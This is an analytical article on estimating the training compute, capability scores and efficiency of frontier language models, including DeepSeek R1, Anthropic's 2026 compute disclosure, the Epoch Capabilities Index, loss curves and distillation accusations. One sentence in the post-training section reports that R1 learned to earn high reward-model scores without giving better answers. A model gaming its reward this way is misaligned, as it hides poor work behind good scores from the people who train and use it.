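DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours in the right-hand column, from 512 H800s running for about 198 hours. The compute and utilisation there come from putting DeepSeek's settings into Epoch AI's formula, so they depend on the average answer length of 4,000 tokens. Longer answers would raise both, but the average would have to be many times longer to bring utilisation near 23%.

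Epoch AI overstated the arithmetic by a factor of about 100 but the chip time by a factor of only five, because it also overestimated how busy the chips were. It assumed that reinforcement learning would keep them as busy as pretraining did, and rejected a utilisation of around 5% as unrealistic. The real figure was probably even lower, and a likely reason is that the chips had to wait for the longest answers. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers per round, enough for 16 steps, so the run had 650 rounds in 198 hours, or one every 18 minutes. For most of the run an answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, which would take 11 minutes to write at 50 tokens a second, about the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. A few very long answers in each round could therefore have kept many chips idle. DeepSeek also mentions that checking the answers, for instance by running the model's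 code, takes a long time.

DeepSeek's table adds 5,000 GPU-hours for preparing fine-tuning data and 41,000 for the second stage, which produced R1. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million was a little more than three times that. Including the training of V3, the model it was built on, R1 cost about $5.9 million. DeepSeek's total excludes its preparatory experiments, which it ran on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters and on an older chip, the A100.

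The reconstruction failed because one guessed setting was wrong by far more than the factor of two that Epoch AI had allowed for. The GPU-hours would have exposed the error, because performing 6.1×10^23 FLOP in 101,000 hours would have required 111% of the peak speed that Epoch AI assumed. The token method also works poorly for reinforcement learning. Measured in FLOP, the first stage of R1's training was about 0.2% of V3's pretraining, but measured in GPU-hours it was nearly 4%. For a newer model with much more reinforcement learning, a FLOP total could fail to reflect a large part of the GPU time.

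### Guessing at closed models

Outsiders usually don't know how many tokens or GPU-hours a company used to train a closed model, so they estimate the compute from what they can observe, such as the price and speed of the service and the chips that the company has.

A model's price is a bad guide to its size. In January 2025, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for its reasoning model o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, which had similar test scores. Epoch AI thought that most of this 27-fold difference was OpenAI's profit margin. Speed is a slightly better guide, and Epoch AI has used it to argue that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. But a company can also make a model faster by letting fewer users share each chip.

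Some estimates start from the chips on which the company will run the model. A comment on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* guesses from the memory of Google's newest AI chips that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model, has about 10 trillion parameters in total. Estimating training compute also requires the number of parameters active for each token, on which the commenters disagree. Mythos would use about 1.25 trillion if one parameter in eight is active, as in most guesses about GPT-4, or about 330 billion if one in 30 is, as in Kimi K2. This choice changes the compute estimate by a factor of almost four, and the number of training tokens also has to be guessed.

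Remarks about training costs can also help. At $2 a GPU-hour and the chip speed that both V3 and Llama 3.1 reached, one dollar buys about 6×10^17 FLOP, so the $20 million to $50 million that Amodei's remark suggests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would buy 1.2×10^25 to 3.1×10^25 FLOP. This assumes Anthropic had similar prices and chip speed, but the range is narrower than most guesses about closed models. The size of a company's whole cluster is much less useful, because most of the compute goes to experiments, as filings by MiniMax and Zhipu AI show.

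The best-known comparison is between R1 and o1. Epoch AI estimated that R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP, including V3, and that o1 took 4×10^25, ten times as much. It called the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate" that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. New evidence supports the first assumption. o1 and GPT-4o have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post of December 2026. Models that share a base model would be expected to match in this way, although two separate models could also match by chance. The match doesn't show how much compute GPT-4o took, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test the assumption about post-training.

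### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) quoted Kaplan as writing that many of the models took "considerably less", and noted that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had clarified that the figure includes post-training.

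Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes such estimates, told backslashN that he had guessed 3×10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, Anthropic's large models from the first part of the year. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, and the token method then gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0×10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he lowered his assumptions to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7.3×10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of his earlier estimate.

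Nesov had estimated the larger size partly from what model Anthropic could serve at its prices with a sensible profit, assuming that the chips serving customers ran at 60% to 70% of capacity. The same prices also fit a smaller model if the chips ran at only about 40%. He also now thinks that Anthropic trained in 16 bits. The run would then have needed about 25,000 chips, half his earlier estimate, even though it took only a quarter of the arithmetic.

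The error in the compute estimate changes the compute multiplier by the same factor. Suppose another laboratory needed 3×10^26 FLOP to train an equally good model. With Nesov's old estimate, the two laboratories would look equally efficient. If the Claude model took 10^26 FLOP, the most that the disclosure allows, Anthropic's multiplier would be 3. It would be about 4 on Nesov's new estimate, and 6 if the model took 5×10^25 FLOP.

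The old Opus estimate would have made DeepSeek's compute saving look four times too large. V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP by the token method. The old estimate of 3×10^26 FLOP for an Opus model is 31 times that, and the new estimate of 7.3×10^25 is only 7.5 times. Neither ratio is a compute multiplier, because DeepSeek itself judged V4-Pro to be some months behind the best closed models, and the V4-Pro figure leaves out post-training.

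Kaplan's disclosure does not correct the estimate for any particular model, because he gave a ceiling for "most" of them and named none. Nesov thinks the ceiling probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that Mythos, the closely related Fable and probably Opus 5.5 took more than 10^26. His new figure is still a guess, and he adjusted it to fit the ceiling, so it is not independent evidence for the ceiling.

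Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, and McCandlish has said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. But he made the disclosure while arguing for tighter rules. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that he wants regulators to cover models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic had earlier supported in California, and that he expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He also accepted that publishing the figure would help competitors.

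If outsiders have overestimated OpenAI's models in the same way, the gap between R1 and o1 would shrink too. With DeepSeek's corrected figures, R1 took about 3.4×10^24 FLOP in all, and Epoch AI's guess for o1 is about 12 times larger. If that guess is four times too high, o1 took only about three times as much compute as R1. But Kaplan was writing about Claude models from 2026, and o1 is an OpenAI model from 2024, so the true ratio could be anywhere between 3 and 12, or outside that range.

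## Putting the models' capabilities on one scale

Even an exact compute figure for o1 wouldn't show how efficiently DeepSeek trained R1, because the two models may not be equally good. If o1 is better, part of its extra compute went into making it better. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In a table from about the end of 2025, Epoch AI gave o1 142.3 points (uncertainty range 139.9 to 143.8) and R1 139.3 (135.2 to 141.2). The ranges overlap, so o1's lead is likely but not certain.

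A small error in a score can cause a large error in a compute multiplier. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, so readers can convert a gap between two scores into compute:

compute factor = 10^(difference in log-odds ÷ 0.79)

A rise in score from 50% to 55% is 0.20 in log-odds, which corresponds to 1.8 times as much compute. A rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to 3.3 times. Anything that adds five points to a score without further training can therefore nearly double a laboratory's apparent efficiency.

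### Test settings that change a score

The choice of benchmark matters most. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with its thinking set to medium, scored 78% on practice questions for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Two models that score near 100% on an easy test may differ widely on a hard one. Laboratories also have different priorities, so a coding test may favour one company and a general knowledge test another.

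Testers often put a few solved questions in the prompt, and this too can change which model looks better. When Google presented Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With five solved examples in the prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Google also had each model write 32 answers with its reasoning, and took the most common answer when enough of them agreed. Gemini Ultra then scored 90.0% and GPT-4 87.3%, so the order reversed without further training of either model. Google's announcement compared Gemini's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4%, although the two figures came from different procedures.

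Reasoning models add another setting, the amount of thinking they may do before they answer. GPT-5 mini has an index score of 142.0 at the medium setting and 144.2 at the high one. The two scores come from different tables, and GPT-5 nano's score differs by a point between those tables at the same setting, so the extra thinking may add only about one point. Thinking uses compute when the model answers a question, not during training. A company can therefore raise a model's score by letting it think longer, and the model will look as if the company had trained it more efficiently. Giving every model the same limit avoids this, but puts models trained to think for a long time at a disadvantage. It is best to report scores at several limits.

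The rules on tools and repeated attempts can even affect how fast models appear to improve. WeirdML V2 tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts, without external tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on an index built from this test, although progress on other measures did speed up around the time that reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the test would underrate a laboratory that had used most of its post-training compute to teach models to use tools.

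Who runs the test also matters, because laboratories can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick their scores. To limit the problem, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they favor the developer. Independent testing doesn't help when a developer has trained its model specifically for a well-known test, since the model will score unusually well whoever runs the test.

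The same is true of test questions that leak into the training data. Suppose one question in ten has leaked and the model has memorised all those answers. If it can solve half of the remaining questions, it will score 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 55% instead of 50%. By the conversion above, that would make its training look 1.8 times as efficient. Laboratories rarely publish full checks for leaked questions, so outsiders usually can't correct for this.

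### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Models from different years often share few benchmarks, because developers stop reporting a benchmark once most new models do well on it. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the ECI links 41 benchmarks through the models that have been tested on more than one of them. If one group of models was tested on benchmarks A and B, and a later group on B and C, the results on B show how hard A is relative to C. Examiners use the same statistical method, item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

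Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model's capability C with its expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a model whose capability equals D should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
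|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point gap in ECI thus appears as 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. A reader who compared only raw scores would think the same two models were much further apart on ARC-AGI.

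Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from test scores alone, without information about compute, release dates or developers. This matters because an index that assumed larger training runs produce better models would partly determine the result of an efficiency comparison in advance.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model scoring 140 isn't 8% more capable than one scoring 130. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point difference in ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length.

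Averaging across many tests can also give a low ECI to a model that is excellent in only one field, so Epoch AI publishes separate scores for areas such as mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these scores keep the difficulties and slopes of the general index but recalculate each model's capability from the chosen tests alone.

### How certain an index score is

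The uncertainty is largest when a model scores near 0% or 100%, because the curve is nearly flat there. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, the uncertainty that a single benchmark leaves is approximately

uncertainty in ECI ≈ 2σ ÷ (α√(p(1 − p)))

where p is the score and σ is the typical error in the score of a model at 50%. For a test with a slope of 0.21 and an error of 5 percentage points, this is about 1 ECI point at a score of 50%, 1.6 at 90% and 4.8 at 99%. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the same effect with FrontierMath's hardest problems. In its simplified model, a score of 50% places a model within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only within about 4.

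Epoch AI made a major revision to the index on 4 November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Publications*). According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. It produces thousands of sets of values, each covering all the models and benchmarks and consistent with the data. For each model, Epoch AI reports the average of its values and a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the middle 90% of them.

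The errors in two models' scores are related, so it is useful to compare the models directly. If Epoch AI has overestimated the difficulty of a test that both models took, both scores will be too high, but the gap between them may still be right. The models' separate uncertainty intervals can therefore overlap even when one model is almost certainly better. With the complete sets of score estimates, an analyst can count how often one model comes out ahead of the other.

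The new formula can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. This makes the index sensitive to the replacement values, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a test with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% would place a model 33 points above the test's difficulty, but 99% would place it only 22 points above. The effect on the final index is smaller because the model's other scores pull the estimate back, but the arbitrary choice of replacement value still has a large influence when a model gets a perfect score.

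The intervals don't account for leaked questions or generous settings, because the statistical method assumes that every score is a fair test of the model. In November 2026, Epoch AI also gave six recent models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of its employees.

In the earlier table, DeepSeek-V3 has 136.5 points on the index, with a range of 131.6 to 139.2, and Llama 3.1 405B has 127.7, with a range of 114.7 to 131.0. The ranges don't quite touch, so V3 is very probably the better model, even though Llama's pretraining took 11.6 times as much compute. If V3 is better, Meta's method would need at least 11.6 times V3's compute to match it, and readers can conclude this without converting points into FLOP. V3 came out five months later, and ordinary progress at six times a year would explain a factor of about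 two, leaving a factor of five or more unexplained.

However, the V3 in the table is the version DeepSeek released in March 2025, while the published GPU-hours are for the December 2024 version. Any training in between may have raised the score but isn't in the compute figure. Such mismatches are easy to miss because companies often keep a model's name when they change the model. For example, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and the October 2024 version has 134.1. The match between V3 and Llama probably still holds, since the December version also did at least as well as Llama on DeepSeek's own tests.

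### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Pretraining loss avoids many of these problems, because measuring it involves no prompts, tools or reasoning time. A loss of 0.904 means a perplexity of e^0.904, or about 2.5, so on average the model is as uncertain as if choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

Loss is also a natural basis for a compute multiplier. A laboratory can train several small models with its old method, plot their loss against compute, and then train one with a new method. The curve shows how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new model's loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

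On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on its own private code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that a later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI staff had long thought about. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how low the loss may go until they can better understand and monitor their models.

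Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve and objected to using loss as the limit. He compared several models' losses with their scores on an index, and IT之家 reported the figures. The last column gives the scores from Epoch AI's earlier public table.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score in Kaplan's comparison | Epoch AI's public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 to 129.8, depending on version |
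| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than both but scores 12 points lower than o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

IT之家 describes the index as Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It uses Epoch AI's method with additional tests, according to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The reference page *Epoch AI* says that most of the internal index's benchmarks are private and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The two sets of scores in the table differ by at most about two points, much less than the gaps on which Kaplan's argument depends.

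Pachocki had already acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. He and Kaplan mostly disagree about how much this matters. Pachocki thinks later training only draws out a model's abilities, and he cites GPT-4, whose skill at reasoning in steps led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. GPT-4.5 is weak evidence against this view because OpenAI released it without the long reasoning training that o1 and o3 had, and a reasoning model built on it might have beaten o3. But the Claude and GPT-4o comparisons show that loss alone can't rank finished models.

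A comparison of efficiency should match loss with pretraining compute, and an index score with all the compute that went into the finished model. Dividing o1's index score by its pretraining compute alone would credit OpenAI's pretraining with a gain that came from reinforcement learning.

### Why the height of two loss curves can't be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own text and in their own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's observation that only the shapes of their curves are therefore comparable. The choice of text matters because some text is easier to predict. Code is more repetitive than a novel, so the same model will usually have a lower loss on code. The training data matters too. Pachocki warned that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data OpenAI trained them on.

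Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a separate problem. In a made-up example, two models predict the same 4,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 900.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 1,000 | 800 |
| Loss per token | 0.900 | 1.125 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Model B looks much worse per token only because its tokens are longer and each one is harder to guess. Bits per byte removes this difference by converting the total loss into bits and dividing it by the length of the text in bytes (total loss ÷ 0.693 ÷ number of bytes). The problem affects real models such as Motif 3, whose tokens cover so much text that its loss per token would be at least 20% higher than that of an equally good model with an ordinary tokenizer.

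Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss even for a given text and tokenizer. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the loss above this floor. Suppose that share is a fifth. The difference between GPT-4o's 0.904 and GPT-4.5's 0.876 would then correspond to 2.1 times the compute if the floor is 0.5, and 3.3 times if it is 0.65.

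Microsoft has made the one direct comparison between laboratories. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and got a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two numbers are in the same units. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that laboratories with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte and would need new shared test sets, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Similar loss doesn't show that the two laboratories pretrain equally efficiently, because efficiency also depends on how much compute each used. Outsiders could run one loss test on all open-weight models without anyone's permission.

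The shape of a curve still shows when a laboratory's pretraining improved and how the pace compares with its own past. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in this period came from post-training and reasoning. Judging the company's efficiency by its pretraining would therefore miss most of that progress.

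### The acceleration of 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.09 in the three years between the releases of GPT-3.5 and o3, then by about 0.14 within 2026 to reach 0.76. The yearly pace therefore became several times faster. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less as it approaches its floor.

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI tests its models on code, so if it had put more code into its training data, the loss would have fallen faster than general ability rose. OpenAI admits that the test text is small, so an unusual sample could distort the results. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the loss of the later models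 would look too high, and the improvement up to 2025 would look too small. The acceleration would then be real but smaller than it looks on the curve.

Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and Anthropic's data partly support him. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a loss curve from the company that ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, with a much lower loss for the November model. Anthropic measured loss on different text from OpenAI, so a quirk of OpenAI's test can't explain the drop, but a shift towards code in both companies' training data still could.

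METR used the ECI in a study of Anthropic and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The ECI shows a smaller acceleration than OpenAI's loss does, partly because the index also counts the gains from reinforcement learning, which were already large in 2024 and 2025.

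A laboratory's loss may fall faster because it used more compute, so a faster fall doesn't prove that the laboratory has become more efficient. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems doing some of the work. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that better methods played a large part in its progress, but it gave no compute figures for the points on its curve.

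### Which measure suits which question

The best evidence for comparing two open-weight models is a set of benchmarks that one independent tester has run on both with the same settings. The tester can match the exact versions to the ones in the technical reports, and the scores can show a small gap that the uncertainty of an index would hide. Several benchmarks are better than one because the order of the models may change from test to test.

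The ECI is more useful when the models have few tests in common, or when one is closed. It works best when the gap is large, such as the nine points between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and when the better model also used less compute. The index doesn't show whether R1 and o1 are equally capable, and most of the compute estimate for o1 is a guess, so comparing them can't give a reliable multiplier.

Pretraining loss is the best measure for the narrower question of how much a laboratory's pretraining method has improved. The laboratory can answer this well because it has the loss and compute of each of its models. Outsiders who see only a loss curve can date the improvements but can't tell how much of each came from better methods. To compare two laboratories' pretraining, they would need the compute of both runs and both models' loss on the same text, in bits per byte. Microsoft and OpenAI have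 supplied the loss figures for one such pair, but outsiders still have no compute figure for the GPT-5.6 Sol base model.

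## Allowing for post-training, data and distillation that the reports leave out

Even an exact count of pretraining compute would cover only part of what goes into a finished model. o1 and GPT-4o have the same pretraining loss and probably the same base model, yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI guessed that o1's extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and thought that using that much compute for more pretraining would barely have changed the scores. Laboratories can also improve a model with data they buy and with the outputs of other models, but a FLOP count of the final run leaves out the resources needed to obtain either.

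### What the reports describe and what they omit

Reinforcement learning requires questions, a way to score the answers, and a rule for adjusting the model after each batch of scores. Technical reports usually explain the rule best. DeepSeek uses one called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in the case of R1, and a program scores them. The rule then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

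advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the scores. GRPO doesn't need that second model, which saves memory and compute.

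If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing because no answer is better than the others, yet the training uses just as much compute. A laboratory that picks questions of the right difficulty will therefore get more from the same compute. The algorithm may matter less than the questions. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a mathematics test with a small model, PPO nearly caught up once the researchers had tuned one of its settings. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reasoning ability comes from hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute.

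DeepSeek has described R1's post-training in unusual detail. R1-Zero, trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, reasoned well, but its output mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read. DeepSeek then had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions, kept the correct and readable answers, improved their style, and fine-tuned the base model on them. After a round of reinforcement learning, the new model wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set. R1-Zero therefore contributed training data to R1 but no parameters.

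In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added reward models, separate models that judge qualities such as helpfulness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this works only once the model's reasoning is solid. DeepSeek used these rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model learned to get high scores without giving better answers.

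The paper also lists the number of questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 general requests. These counts don't match the description of R1-Zero's training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but only about 80,000 of the listed questions test reasoning. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one listed.

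A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported using more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to teach the model to use tools. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository, where the model takes actions and a program checks the result. The count doesn't show how difficult or realistic the environments are, so readers can't tell whether another laboratory could get the same improvement from 1,800 of its own. The scoring rules matter too. DeepSeek trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data, added material on mathematical proofs and reduced the penalty for long answers. It reported that the variant outperformed GPT-5, while the ordinary V3.2 matched it.

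### How much compute goes into post-training

DeepSeek's reports provide the best published series of figures, which show a steep rise. The table compares each model's post-training with its base model's pretraining.

| Model | Post-training as a share of pretraining | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% | 5,000 GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 5.5% | 147,000 GPU-hours |
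| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | more than 10% | DeepSeek's statement |
| OLMo 3 32B (2025) | about 19% | 9 of 56 days on the cluster |
| o1 (2024) | less than 10% | Epoch AI's guess |

If V3.2's "more than 10%" refers to V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, its post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times as many as V3's. DeepSeek also trained a specialist model for each of six fields, such as mathematics and web search, each with a large amount of reinforcement learning, and used their outputs to train the final model. It isn't clear whether the "more than 10%" includes training these specialists. V3.2 also had 944 billion tokens of additional pretraining to learn a form of attention that needs less computation, which would take another 170,000 GPU-hours at V3's speed. Adding only the "more than 10%" to V3's pretraining would leave this out, along with any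 training between V3 and V3.1, the model that V3.2 started from.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute had a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Nine of those days were for post-training, including several runs of each stage with different settings and time for testing the model. If the whole cluster was in use, post-training took about 221,000 GPU-hours, 50% more than DeepSeek reported for R1. But DeepSeek's figure excludes its preparatory experiments, so the Allen Institute may look less efficient only because it reported more of its work.

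The share at the leading American laboratories may be much higher by now. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. DeepSeek's growth was far slower. At a tenfold increase every five months, R1's 5.5% would have grown to more than eight times the pretraining compute by the time of V3.2, but DeepSeek described V3.2's share only as "exceeding 10%". Epoch AI also put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, apparently from its own early reconstruction, but DeepSeek's later figures make it about 4% of the GPU-hours. Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models includes post-training but doesn't separate it.

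Post-training can have a large effect on a comparison even when it uses little compute. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro and R1 scored 84.0%. By the conversion from Mertens and colleagues, that gain is equivalent to using about 4.4 times as much training compute, but R1's post-training added only 5.5% to V3's pretraining compute. A laboratory that released a model just before it learned to do reasoning training would look several times less efficient than the same laboratory a few months later.

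### Data that no FLOP count shows

DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked them. The company's figure of $294,000 for R1 covers only GPU-hours, so it excludes these wages. Data from experts can cost far more. A hypothetical laboratory that bought 10,000 worked solutions at $100 each would spend $1 million, more than three times R1's reported cost. The solutions would raise the model's scores and add almost nothing to its compute, so the laboratory would appear to have a better training method when it had paid for better data.

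A count of the final training run's compute leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic text, which other models write. Microsoft used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to write the synthetic data for phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case, but its estimates of training compute exclude synthetic data generation for every model, so comparisons based on them make laboratories that use a lot of synthetic data look more efficient than they are. An equally capable model trained with no synthetic data and 1.25 times phi-4's pretraining compute would look 20% less efficient, even though the two totals were equal.

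Models also prepare and score much of the data. DeepSeek used an earlier model, V2.5, to help write tests for more than 7,600 programming problems. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, it collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had V3 judge each pair four times. The reward model has the same architecture as R1, so it takes a lot of compute to run, and DeepSeek's cost table has no separate entry for training it. Moonshot used models to generate training environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and grading criteria.

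### The accusations of distillation

Distillation goes further, because the student model learns from answers that took all of the teacher model's training to produce. In the original method, the student is trained on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's written answers, and most people now call training on those distillation too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models, from adversarial distillation.

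Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter as complaining of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. According to Just Security, OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and hidden their requests behind other companies' services.

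Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The breakdown in the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI took from Nathan Lambert.

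| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | coding agents | 130 billion |

These amounts are tiny next to a pretraining corpus but large for post-training. Even MiniMax's is under 1% of the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used for Kimi K2, but it may be 30 times the roughly 4.3 billion tokens in R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples. Lambert thought that 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" post-training. DeepSeek's amount is much smaller, but Just Security notes that DeepSeek in effect used Claude as a reward model, and even a short grade can be useful for training.

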